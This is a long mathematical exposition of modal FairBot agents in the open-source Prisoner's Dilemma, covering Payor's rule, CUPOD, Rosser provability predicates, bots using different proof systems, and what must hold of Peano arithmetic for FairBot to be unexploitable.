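A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* showed that Payor's rule is equivalent to FairBot's. Suppose A holds, so that □(□A → B) holds. Condition 3 gives □□(□A → B), which is equivalent to □A by the bot's rule. Applying condition 3 again gives □□A. By condition 2, □(□A → B) and □□A together give □B. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), which is equivalent to A. PA therefore proves A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. The Kripke-frame post presented Payor's bot as a different kind of FairBot in March 2026, but its July sequel was titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

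Slepnev's condition, □(p ↔ q), also reduces to □q, as the previous section showed. These coincidences prompted *Is there only one FairBot?*, which suggests that every unexploitable modal agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself might be FairBot.

A reply confirmed this for formulas in which no box lies inside another. We can check this if we assume that PA is sound. The action of a bot defined by such a formula depends only on whether □q, □¬q and □⊥ are true, where q is "the opponent cooperates".

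- The bot must defect when PA proves ¬q, or DefectBot would exploit it.
- It must also defect when PA proves neither q nor ¬q. Otherwise it would lose to an opponent that cooperates exactly when □⊥ is true. That opponent always defects, but PA cannot prove that it does.
- It must cooperate when PA proves q, or it would never cooperate with anyone.

Only □q and □q ∧ ¬□⊥ meet these requirements. The second formula gives p ↔ □p ∧ ¬□⊥ when the bot plays itself. On the chain, p is false at world 0 and therefore at every later world, so the bot defects against itself, which leaves only □q.

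With nested boxes the suggestion fails. The reply's counterexample is the bot with the rule p ↔ □□q, which we met as an opponent of PrudentBot. It passes both tests:

- **It cooperates with itself.** The equation is p ↔ □□p. Condition 3 gives □p → □□p, so PA proves □p → p, and Löb's theorem gives p.
- **It is unexploitable if PA is sound.** If the bot cooperates, then PA proves □q. Soundness makes □q true, so PA proves q, and soundness makes q true as well.

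But it is not equivalent to FairBot. Against DefectBot, its action is □□⊥ and FairBot's is □⊥, and these formulas have different truth values at world 1 of the chain.

If PA is sound, □q and □□q are either both true or both false, so FairBot and the □□q bot take the same action against any opponent that treats them alike. But PA can't prove that □q and □□q are equivalent. Only an opponent that reasons about the bots can distinguish between them. For example, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the □□q bot.

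Adding more boxes (□□□q and so on) gives infinitely many more counterexamples. No two of these bots are equivalent, but they all cooperate with each other, because each of their actions is true at world 0 and at every later world.

### The mirror-image bot

All these bots need a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Barasz and colleagues say this difference breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If so, reversing the roles of the two actions should reverse the result.

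Critch and colleagues study the reversed bot under the name CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. (Their bots stop searching at a fixed proof length, but the version without a limit behaves in the same way here.) Its rule is

[CUPOD(X)] ↔ ¬□¬[X(CUPOD)].

Let d be the statement "CUPOD defects against CUPOD". The rule becomes d ↔ □d, the same equation as for FairBot, and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ d. Two copies of CUPOD therefore defect.

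Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect CUPOD to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot, because it seems nicer. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never exploits anyone, since it defects only against opponents that defect. But it can be exploited, and FairBot exploits it. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with CUPOD" and q be "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot". The equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p, with these values on the chain:

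| World | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so FairBot scores 3 and CUPOD scores 0. PA proves neither that CUPOD cooperates nor that FairBot defects, so each bot takes its default action.

For bots with a limited search, Critch and colleagues could only conjecture this outcome. They considered an argument from symmetry, but noted that swapping C and D in the bots' code does not swap them inside the proof checker. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing a symmetric proof system. Its language has one constant for each action, and its axioms require one constant to be 0 and the other to be 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two constants therefore turns any proof into another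 proof of the same length.

Exchanging C and D throughout both programs therefore reverses both players' actions. It also turns FairBot and CUPOD into each other, so the match is the same except that the players have swapped places. This means the two bots must take opposite actions against each other. FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a bot that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

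### Neutral bots

In the comment thread where the doubter asked for a formal definition of FairBot, participants also discussed a "neutral" bot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it can prove that its opponent defects. One commenter was fairly sure this bot was inconsistent. Another suggested two ways to define it, depending on which test came first, and guessed the two versions would behave differently.

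If we read the description as two rules that PA must prove, □q → p and □¬q → ¬p, then no bot can satisfy them unless PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove both q and ¬q, so the rules would require the bot to both cooperate and defect. PA could therefore use the rules to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

Putting the tests in order removes the conflict, because the bot then never reaches the second test if the first succeeds. We must also choose a default for when both tests fail. This gives four bots, each with a fully modalized formula:

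| First test | Default | Rule | Action against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent cooperates | Defect | p ↔ □q | Cooperates |
| Opponent cooperates | Cooperate | p ↔ □q ∨ ¬□¬q | Cooperates |
| Opponent defects | Cooperate | p ↔ ¬□¬q | Defects |
| Opponent defects | Defect | p ↔ □q ∧ ¬□¬q | Defects |

The first row is FairBot and the third is CUPOD. When a bot plays itself, the result depends on the order of the tests, not on the default. If the test for cooperation comes first, PA proves □p → p, and Löb's theorem gives p. If the test for defection comes first, PA proves □¬p → ¬p, and the theorem gives ¬p.

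The default does matter when a bot that tests for cooperation first plays one that tests for defection first. On the chain, their actions change between worlds 0 and 1, and from world 2 on each takes its default. If PA is sound, it proves nothing about what either bot does.

Slepnev had already described a program with ordered tests. In the wiki version of *AI cooperation in practice*, the program looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if it finds none. He argued that it returns 1. By the same reasoning, it would return 2 if it tested for 2 first. The next section covers a different case, a bot that runs a single search and acts on whichever proof it finds first.

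### Do the results describe people?

The commenter who guessed the effect of the order accepted the mathematics behind results like these, but denied that it tells us anything about people who state similar rules. Suppose Alice says that she will cooperate if she knows you will, and otherwise defect. Bob says that he will defect if he knows you will, and otherwise cooperate. Alice's words match FairBot's rule and Bob's match CUPOD's. Yet the commenter would rather play against Bob, and expected two people like Bob to cooperate far more often than two people like Alice.

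This is a good objection to applying the theorem to people, but not to the theorem itself, which is about programs whose actions depend on whether a formal proof exists. Barasz and colleagues claim no direct implications for humans, whose ability to read each other bears "only the slightest analogy" to their setup. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also treats the result as a proof of concept for programs, which can be transparent to one another in a way humans cannot.

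The commenter's prediction is also reasonable for players who can never be certain what the others will do. They take their default action, so two Bobs cooperate and two Alices defect. Programs that stop searching too soon also take their default action. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CUPOD that checks only proofs of up to ten characters. It cooperates even with DefectBot, because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects.

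Even a careful reasoner need not obey Löb's theorem if "know" means something like "think very likely". In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Abram Demski points out that someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x improbable. PA, by contrast, can prove "if x is provable, then x is true" exactly when it can prove x. Demski thinks Payor's lemma is more likely than Löb's theorem to have a useful version for probabilities.

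Critch and colleagues are more willing to apply the results outside computing, though to institutions, not individuals. They imagine two organisations that have inspected each other's policies, staff and culture, each of which will cooperate if it concludes that the other will. The two sign a document predicting that they will cooperate, citing the document itself and the inspection records as grounds. The prediction is circular, but it can come true because both sides act on it. A prediction of defection could come true in the same way for two organisations with CUPOD's policy, so Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt FairBot's policy before becoming transparent. Barasz and colleagues also consider governments and corporations closer to their agents than individuals are, but do not think applying the theorems to them would be straightforward. The signed document works only if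 each side can tell from the records what the other will do, and a FairBot-like organisation that remains unsure will defect.

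## Does the result depend on how provability is expressed?

The result can depend on how provability is expressed. Many formulas of arithmetic are true of exactly the code numbers of PA's theorems, but PA doesn't prove the same things about all these formulas. Löb's theorem holds for the standard formula Prov(x), "there is a proof of x", but fails for some of the others. If we build FairBot with a formula for which the theorem fails, its rule may no longer determine what it does against itself.

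### Formulas that pick out the same theorems

As Halbach and Visser recount in *The Henkin Sentence*, the logician Georg Kreisel proposed a test in 1953 for whether a formula P(x) expresses provability in a system: for every number n, the system must prove P(n) exactly when n is the code of one of its theorems.

If PA is sound, Prov passes this test in PA, but so do some odd formulas. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, describes one due to Andrzej Mostowski: "there is a proof of x that is not a proof of 0 ≠ 0". If PA is consistent, it has no proof of 0 ≠ 0, so the extra clause excludes no proofs. PA can prove by pure logic that 0 ≠ 0 has no proof of this kind, but it cannot prove the same about Prov, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

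Any formula that passes Kreisel's test satisfies the first derivability condition, but Löb's theorem also needs the other two. Mostowski's formula fails condition 2, which requires PA to prove that if φ → ψ and φ are provable, then so is ψ. PA proves 0 = 1 → 0 ≠ 0, so if condition 2 held, PA would prove that a proof of 0 = 1 yields a proof of 0 ≠ 0 of Mostowski's kind. PA also proves that no such proof of 0 ≠ 0 exists, so it would prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, and therefore that PA is consistent.

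Very few modal principles hold for every formula of this sort. Kurahashi proves in *The provability logic of all provability predicates* that these principles are exactly the theorems of a logic called N, which consists of propositional logic and the rule that derives □A from A. N has neither the distribution axiom nor Löb's axiom, so the fixed point theorem for GL does not carry over to it.

### Rosser's predicate

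J. Barkley Rosser introduced a more natural alternative in 1936, when he strengthened Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A sentence φ is provable in Rosser's sense, written □ᴿφ here, if some number y codes a proof of φ and no number up to y codes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, the second clause excludes nothing, so □ᴿφ and □φ are true of the same sentences. But Rosser's predicate has two properties that together make uniqueness fail:

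- **If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □ᴿφ.** Let n code a proof of φ. No number up to n codes a proof of ¬φ, and PA can check this by calculation, because there are only finitely many numbers to check.
- **If PA ⊢ ¬φ, then PA ⊢ ¬□ᴿφ.** Let m code a proof of ¬φ. PA can check that no number up to m codes a proof of φ. Any proof of φ would therefore have a larger code number than this proof of ¬φ, so it would not count.

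Both arguments assume that PA is consistent. If it isn't, PA proves everything and both properties hold trivially.

Both ⊤ and ⊥ are solutions of p ↔ □ᴿp, because PA proves □ᴿ⊤ and refutes □ᴿ⊥. With the ordinary box, ⊥ (that is, 0 = 1) was not a solution of p ↔ □p, because PA could not prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which covers only predicates that satisfy the derivability conditions. Since PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, no Rosser predicate can satisfy both condition 2 and condition 3. Kurahashi reports that some satisfy condition 2, some condition 3, and some neither.

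We can use the two solutions to build two bots with the same rule. The diagonal lemma gives formulas RB₁ and RB₂ for which PA proves, for every x:

- RB₁(x) ↔ [x = ⌜RB₁⌝ ∨ Provᴿ(s(x, ⌜RB₁⌝))]
- RB₂(x) ↔ [x ≠ ⌜RB₂⌝ ∧ Provᴿ(s(x, ⌜RB₂⌝))]

Here Provᴿ is Rosser's predicate, and s(x, ⌜RB₁⌝) is the code of the sentence "x cooperates with RB₁", as before. RB₁ cooperates with its own exact code, and RB₂ defects against its own exact code. Both act as a FairBot with Rosser's box would against every other opponent.

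Despite the extra clauses, both bots satisfy FairBot's rule with Rosser's box, [RB(X) = C] ↔ □ᴿ[X(RB) = C], against every opponent, including themselves. PA proves that RB₁ cooperates with itself, so by the first property it also proves that this cooperation is provable in Rosser's sense. PA proves that RB₂ defects against itself, so by the second property it also proves that RB₂'s cooperation with itself is not provable in Rosser's sense. The rule therefore allows either outcome, and whether a bot cooperates with itself depends on how the programmer built it.

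The same trick fails with the ordinary box. We can still write a formula like RB₂ with Prov in place of Provᴿ, and the resulting bot will defect against itself. But it will not satisfy FairBot's rule, because PA would have to prove that there is no proof of the bot's cooperation, which PA cannot do.

The equation p ↔ □ᴿp can also have solutions that PA neither proves nor refutes. Kurahashi (2014), in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles*, shows that such solutions exist for some choices of the formula for "y codes a proof of x" in Rosser's definition. A bot whose action against itself was such a solution would defect if PA is sound, because PA could not prove that it cooperates. PA also could not prove that it defects. For at least one other choice of formula, such solutions are ruled out by a weak form of Löb's theorem: if PA proves □ᴿφ → φ, then it proves either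 φ or ¬φ.

Other matches also become less definite. One example is an opponent that does the opposite of what FairBot does to it. If q means "the opponent cooperates", the ordinary box gives q ↔ ¬□q, which has exactly one solution, ¬□⊥. Rosser's box gives q ↔ ¬□ᴿq, whose solutions are called Rosser sentences. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay proved in 1979 that whether all Rosser sentences are provably equivalent depends on how Rosser's predicate is constructed, as *Extensional Independence* (2025) notes. According to Halbach and Visser, Kreisel never found this work convincing and hoped that some natural condition was missing.

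### Kreisel's answer to Henkin

Kreisel had reached a similar conclusion in his reply to Henkin's question about sentences that express their own provability. He argued that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability, and gave one formula that leads to a provable sentence and another that leads to a refutable one.

Henkin suggested simpler versions of both, and Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, work through the refutable case. By the diagonal lemma, there is a term k that refers to the code of this sentence, which we can call K:

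k ≠ k ∧ Prov(k)

K is refutable, because k ≠ k is false. Now define a new predicate:

Prov′(x) := x ≠ k ∧ Prov(x)

Prov′ excludes K from the theorems. If PA is consistent, K is not a theorem anyway, so Prov′ still passes Kreisel's test. Substituting k for x in Prov′(x) gives K itself. K therefore ascribes provability to itself, in the sense of Prov′, and PA refutes it.

Prov′ fails condition 2 for the same reason as Mostowski's formula, so it can treat provably equivalent sentences differently. PA refutes both K and 0 = 1, which makes them provably equivalent, but only K solves p ↔ Prov′(p). The sentence 0 = 1 is not a solution because Prov′(0 = 1) is equivalent to Prov(0 = 1), and PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

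In a 1954 review, Henkin objected to examples like these on the grounds that a formula such as "x is provable or x equals q" expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even if both are true of the same numbers. Kreisel's paper had left open what happens with the standard formula, and Löb's theorem settled the question in 1955.

Löb needed only conditions that every reasonable way of expressing provability meets, so he did not have to say exactly which formulas express it. Some unreasonable formulas also meet them, such as x = x, which nobody would read as "x is provable". Halbach and Visser add that the first version of Löb's paper dealt only with Henkin's question, and that Henkin was the referee who suggested the general theorem.

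The result can depend on how a sentence is made to refer to itself, as well as on the provability predicate. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, Halbach (2021) points out that applying the standard diagonal construction to Prov′ produces a provable sentence. This sentence is not K, so PA can prove that the clause x ≠ k holds for it. Its equation then reduces to p ↔ □p, so Löb's theorem makes it provable. A FairBot built from Prov′ by the template method of the second section would therefore cooperate with itself, provided that the sentence for its match with itself is not K.

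Using only the standard construction doesn't avoid the problem. Halbach cites a predicate found by Albert Visser for which that construction yields a refutable sentence, and one found by Lavinia Picollo for which it yields a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Both predicates pass Kreisel's test. If a predicate satisfies the derivability conditions, however, every way of constructing the sentence gives a theorem.

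### A bot that acts on the first proof it finds

In the comment thread where the doubter asked for a formal definition of FairBot, one participant proposed a third version of the "neutral" bot. The two versions in the previous section run one complete search for a proof and then another. This one runs a single search for both kinds of proof:

```
Input:  source code of the agent X
Output: C or D

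for each PA proof, in order of code number:
    if it proves "X defects against this bot" then
        return D
    if it proves "X cooperates with this bot" then
        return C
```

If PA proves neither statement, the program runs forever. In arithmetic we can count this as defection, since the formula expressing that the bot cooperates is then false. The bot follows FairBot's rule with Rosser's box, because it cooperates exactly when there is a proof that X cooperates and no earlier proof that X defects.

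When this bot plays itself, its equation is p ↔ □ᴿp, which does not determine whether it cooperates. Löb's theorem settled the question for the bot that tests for cooperation first, because PA could prove □p → p from that bot's code. For this bot, a proof of p leads to cooperation only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬p. To rule out such a smaller proof in general, PA would need to prove its own consistency. The program still has a definite action, but we can't work it out from the rule alone.

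One advantage of this bot over FairBot is that PA proves it defects against DefectBot. This follows from the second property of Rosser's predicate, because PA proves that DefectBot defects. PA cannot prove the same about FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ is true.

This same fact shows that the bot is not a modal agent. PA proves that the bot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But a modal agent treats all opponents alike at world 0 of the chain. If PA proved that a modal agent treated these two differently, it would rule out world 0 and so prove ¬□⊥, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

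GL cannot express the bot's rule, because □A means only that A has a proof, not where that proof comes in a list. To express the order of proofs, Guaspari and Solovay added new symbols to the modal language. As Sasaki and Ohama (2003) explain in *The provability logic R− introduced by Guaspari and Solovay*, □A ≺ □B means that A has a proof smaller than any proof of B, and a companion symbol, ≼, allows the two proofs to be equal. In arithmetic, these symbols compare the numbers that make two existential statements true. PA can prove some general facts about these comparisons. For example, Kurahashi (2021) notes in *Some observations on the FGH theorem* that if at least one of A and B is provable, then exactly one of □A ≼ □B and □B ≺ □A holds. But PA can't always prove which one holds.

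### Other codings and programming languages

Most differences between two FairBots don't affect whether they cooperate. Suppose they use different systems of code numbers, and write □₁ and □₂ for provability as expressed in each system. If PA can verify a translation of formulas and proofs between the two systems, it proves □₁φ ↔ □₂φ for every φ. We can then replace one box with the other, and the proof of mutual cooperation still works. The same applies to bots written in different programming languages.

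With a sufficiently strange coding, PA can still refute a sentence that ascribes provability to itself. Grabmayr and colleagues start with a standard coding in which every code number is even, so PA refutes Prov(n) for each odd n. They then choose a suitable odd number m and change only the code of the sentence "Prov(m)", to m, so that the sentence ascribes provability to itself.

Prov is still true of exactly the theorems, since the one sentence whose code number changed is not a theorem. But Prov no longer satisfies the derivability conditions. PA also cannot prove that the two codings agree about this sentence, because PA refutes Prov(m) but cannot prove that its old code number does not belong to a theorem.

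### FairBots with different axioms

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different systems. Barasz and colleagues state that it is enough for the two systems to share a common part S that meets three requirements:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Both systems prove everything that S proves.
- S can prove that they do.

For example, one bot could use PA and the other ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, since ZFC proves every theorem of PA, translated into the language of sets.

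The two systems can even contradict each other. Suppose that the first FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom □⊥, which says that PA is inconsistent, and the second searches in PA+1, whose extra axiom is ¬□⊥. Write □₁ and □₂ for provability in these two systems, and □ for provability in PA, which is their common part. Let A be "the first bot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second bot cooperates with the first". PA proves:

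1. A ↔ □₁B and B ↔ □₂A, from the two bots' rules.
2. □B → □₁B and □A → □₂A, because both systems include all of PA's axioms.
3. □B → A and □A → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem, as for two FairBots that both use PA.

A proof in PA is also a proof in each of the larger systems. The first bot therefore finds a proof of B, the second finds a proof of A, and they cooperate. Neither proof needs the axioms on which the systems disagree. (The false axiom □⊥ can mislead the first bot against other opponents, as the next section explains.)

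The third requirement matters because line 2 has to be a theorem of PA. When the bot that acts on the first proof it finds plays an ordinary FairBot, the first two requirements are met if PA is consistent, because everything PA proves is then also provable in Rosser's sense. But PA can't prove □φ → □ᴿφ for every φ. If it could, it would prove □⊥ → □ᴿ⊥, and since it also proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, it would prove its own consistency. The argument therefore fails at line 2 and doesn't guarantee that these two bots cooperate.

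## What must be true of the proof system for FairBot to be safe?

A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom □⊥ still cooperates with other FairBots, but some opponents can exploit it. How much we have to assume about a proof system depends on what we want to claim and on which opponents FairBot may face. For the version that uses PA, the assumptions are:

| Claim | What must be true of PA |
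|---|---|
| FairBot exists and satisfies its rule | It includes basic arithmetic |
| Two FairBots cooperate | It satisfies the derivability conditions |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | It is consistent |
| No program that always halts exploits FairBot | It is consistent |
| No program exploits FairBot, even one that may run forever | It proves no false sentence of the form "this program returns C" |
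| No formula of arithmetic exploits FairBot | It is sound |

The assumptions in the last four rows are necessary as well as sufficient. If one of them fails, so does the claim beside it.

### Proofs of the claims

FairBot's existence needs almost nothing, since the construction of FB works in Robinson arithmetic and in every stronger system, consistent or not.

The cooperation of two FairBots doesn't depend on PA being sound. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Written out, p states that some number codes a proof of p in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA has such a proof, so the number exists and p is true. This argument doesn't assume that PA is sound, not even about p, so it would still hold if PA proved many false things about other matters.

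FairBot's action against DefectBot is □⊥, as the section on matches showed, so FairBot defects exactly if PA is consistent.

Suppose the opponent is a program Y that halts and returns D when given FairBot's code. PA can reproduce Y's finite run step by step, so it proves that Y returns D and not C. If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that Y returns C, so FairBot defects. Consistency is also necessary, because an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot returns C, even though DefectBot always halts and returns D, and FairBot would then cooperate with DefectBot.

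This argument fails for a program that runs forever, because PA has no finished calculation to reproduce. We count running forever as defection. If FairBot cooperates with such a program, PA proves that the program returns C, which is false. We can rule this out only by assuming that PA never proves a false sentence of this form, a property called Σ₁-soundness. Consistency is enough, however, for an opponent like CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a certain proof. If CUPOD defects, it has found that proof, and PA can check it.

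For any sentence S, there is an agent that ignores its input and cooperates exactly when S is true. If PA proved a false S, FairBot would cooperate with this agent and the agent would defect. So FairBot is safe against every agent defined by a formula only if PA is sound. Soundness is also enough, because FairBot cooperates only with agents that PA proves will cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues require the proof system to be sound because their agents can be any formulas with one free variable. LaVictoire requires only consistency, which is enough when every agent returns C or D.

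### An exploited FairBot

Consistency is not always enough. As a counterexample, let T be PA plus the axiom □⊥, which states that PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, then T is also consistent, as the first section showed, but its extra axiom is false. Let FB_T be the FairBot that searches for proofs in T, and let Y be an agent that ignores its input and cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction.

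1. T proves □⊥, because it is an axiom.
2. T therefore proves that Y cooperates with FB_T.
3. FB_T finds this proof and cooperates.
4. PA doesn't prove a contradiction, so Y defects.

FB_T scores 0 and Y scores 3. As a program, Y would check PA's proofs one by one and return C if it found a contradiction, but it would run forever. If we gave it a time limit, it would return D when the time ran out. T could then prove this by calculation, so FB_T would defect.

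T is consistent even though it proves, for each number n, that n does not code a PA proof of a contradiction, and also proves that some number does. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the facts about particular numbers, and these leave infinitely many other numbers that might code the contradiction. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives the general result that a consistent theory of this kind stays consistent if we add the statement that it is inconsistent, together with all the facts about particular numbers. The enlarged theory has a model with "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of these satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction", although it corresponds to no actual proof.

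FB_T also loses to PB′, a less artificial opponent than Y. PB′ is the simplified PrudentBot from the section on matches, and it runs both of its tests in PA. It cooperates with FB_T only if PA proves that FB_T defects against DefectBot, which amounts to proving that T is consistent. PA cannot prove this, because T's consistency implies PA's, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PB′ therefore defects. But T proves that PA proves everything, so T proves that both of PB′'s tests succeed and that PB′ cooperates. FB_T therefore cooperates and scores 0 again.

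FB_T defects against DefectBot because T is consistent. However, T proves the false statement that FB_T cooperates with DefectBot. From its axiom that PA is inconsistent, T proves that T is also inconsistent, and therefore that FB_T cooperates with everyone.

### What PA can prove about FairBot's safety

PA can prove that if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove that FairBot defects without that assumption. PA+1 can, because its axioms include ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent.

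Löb's theorem, which makes two FairBots cooperate, also prevents PA from proving its own consistency if PA is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that substituting ⊥ for φ in Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about other opponents too. Let q be "Y cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is safe against Y if its cooperation implies q. Since FairBot cooperates exactly when □q is true, its safety against Y is the statement □q → q. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement only if it proves q. If Y defects, q is false, so PA cannot prove that FairBot is safe against Y unless PA has a false theorem.

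PA+1 proves a single sentence stating that no program that halts on FairBot's code exploits FairBot. The argument about halping programs can be formalized in PA except for the premise that PA is consistent, which PA+1 has as an axiom. But PA+1 does not prove that FairBot is safe against the agent Y from the last example. Y's cooperation is equivalent to □⊥, so safety against Y is □□⊥ → □⊥. Together with ¬□⊥, this would give ¬□□⊥, the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PA+2 has ¬□□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot is safe against Y. Other opponents require PA+3, PA+4 and so on.

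A stronger proof system still can't prove that the FairBot using it is safe. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent, and proving its consistency requires PA+2. The bot that acts on the first proof it finds avoids this problem, but Löb's theorem no longer guarantees that it cooperates with itself.

Sergei Artemov rejects the usual conclusion that PA cannot prove its own consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he expresses consistency as an infinite list of sentences instead of a single one. The nth sentence states that the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. He constructs a procedure that turns any n into a PA proof of the nth sentence, and PA proves that the procedure always works. He calls the procedure and the proof that it works, taken together, a selector proof.

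The procedure avoids the limit set by Tarski's theorem by handling one derivation at a time, since arithmetic has a truth formula for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a derivation, the procedure picks a level high enough for every line. It then shows that the axioms used are true and that each step preserves truth, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1.

Artemov argues that this removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, but the barrier remains for FairBot. Artemov agrees that PA doesn't prove the single sentence ¬□⊥, which we need to show that FairBot defects against DefectBot. With a selector proof, PA can show that any particular number isn't the proof that would make FairBot cooperate with DefectBot, but it can't conclude that no such number exists. Grobner adds that selector proofs don't yield the general principle □φ → φ either, which is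 the form that FairBot's safety takes.

Grobner also proves that every theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms has a selector proof of its own consistency. T is one such theory, so it has a selector proof even though Y and PB′ both exploit the FairBot that uses it. *Properties of Selector Proofs* finds that PA can provide selector proofs of consistency for infinitely many sound theories stronger than itself, but Artemov reports that it cannot do so for PA+1 or its extensions.

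### Grounds for trusting PA

The simplest argument that PA is sound is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. PA is therefore also consistent. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, notes that we can carry out this argument in ZFC and in much weaker systems.

The argument for PA's soundness assumes that the sequence 0, 1, 2, ... makes sense. Its main premise is that every formula of arithmetic expresses a meaningful property of numbers, however many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in it. Some mathematicians doubt this, because no general method can determine which numbers have such a property. But anyone who lets arbitrary formulas play the Prisoner's Dilemma has already accepted the premise, since an agent's action is the truth value of a sentence. The last row of the table makes sense only to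 someone who accepts it.

A more cautious person could admit only programs as players. They would then need PA to be right only about which programs return C. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof supports PA's correctness here without assuming that every formula is meaningful. Chow explains the proof as a game against an adversary, played with a finite number of sentences on a board, in which you try to make one of them a true equation between particular numbers.

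- If you point to a sentence of the form "A or B", you add A or B to the board. If you point to "some x has property P", you choose a number and add the claim that it has P.
- If you point to "A and B" or "every x has property P", the adversary chooses instead, and the new sentence replaces the old one.

Gentzen showed how to turn any PA proof into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves. There is no winning strategy for 0 = 1, because it is already a false equation, so PA doesn't prove it.

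The game also supports the stronger assumption in the fifth row of the table. Suppose PA proves that an equation has a solution. You make all the choices in this game, so a winning strategy must lead to numbers that solve the equation. We can express "this program returns C" as a claim that an equation has a solution, so PA can't prove it if it's false.

The proof must also show that the games end, and Gentzen used ordinals for this. We can write the ordinals he needed as finite nested lists whose entries never increase from left to right. We compare two lists entry by entry, like words in a dictionary. The smallest lists are `[]`, `[[]]`, `[[], []]` and `[[], [], []]`. The list `[[[]]]` is larger than every list whose entries are all `[]`. A sequence that descends from `[[[]]]` must next reach one of these smaller lists. That list can be as long as we like, but every later step must shorten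 it, so the sequence stops.

Gentzen's proof needs the principle that every computable descending sequence of nested lists stops. Mathematicians call these lists the ordinals below ε₀. According to Chow, the rest of the proof can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak system that doesn't refer to infinite sets. PA can prove the principle for lists nested to any fixed depth, but not for all depths at once, because it would then prove its own consistency.

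A consistency proof for PA doesn't have to use a system stronger than PA, and so assume more than it proves, though people often conclude from Gödel's theorem that it does. PRA with Gentzen's principle is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, because it proves PA's consistency, which PA cannot, but lacks PA's induction for arbitrary formulas. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another consistency proof, which Gödel presented in lectures at Yale in 1941 and which uses a theory of computable operations on functions instead of ordinals.

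### Doubts about PA

A few mathematicians have remained unconvinced that PA is consistent. In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky said he suspected that someone might find a contradiction in PA. He objected that Gentzen's principle goes beyond the usual kinds of induction. Chow replies that if Voevodsky would accept only a consistency proof in a system strictly weaker than PA, Gödel's theorem rules out any such proof, so the objection doesn't show a particular weakness in PA or in Gentzen's argument.

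Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, went further and announced in 2011 that he had proved PA inconsistent. He withdrew the claim after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error. He kept working on a proof, and his unfinished manuscript appeared as Nelson (2015), *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic*.

Nelson's doubt also came from a worry about circular definitions, in his case about numbers. The equations for exponentiation are supposed to reduce any expression such as 2^(2^5) to an ordinary numeral after enough steps. Nelson objected that, in general, we can express how many steps are enough only with expressions of the same kind, so the argument that the calculation ends is circular. His objection challenges the step-by-step descent that makes the definition of exponentiation acceptable to most mathematicians. In an afterword to the manuscript, Sam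 Buss and Tao identify a gap in Nelson's planned proof, where one step seems to require a system to prove its own consistency. They add that they believe PA is consistent.

*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) argues that someone who accepts only finitary reasoning must either accept a principle like Gentzen's or Gödel's, or doubt that PA is consistent. Chow cites a result by Harvey Friedman that connects PA with everyday mathematics. If PA is inconsistent, so is a weak base theory combined with the theorem that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. Someone who doubts PA's consistency must therefore doubt the consistency of that combination too.

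None of this affects whether FairBot is well defined, because neither the construction of FB nor the proof that GL is consistent assumes that PA is consistent.

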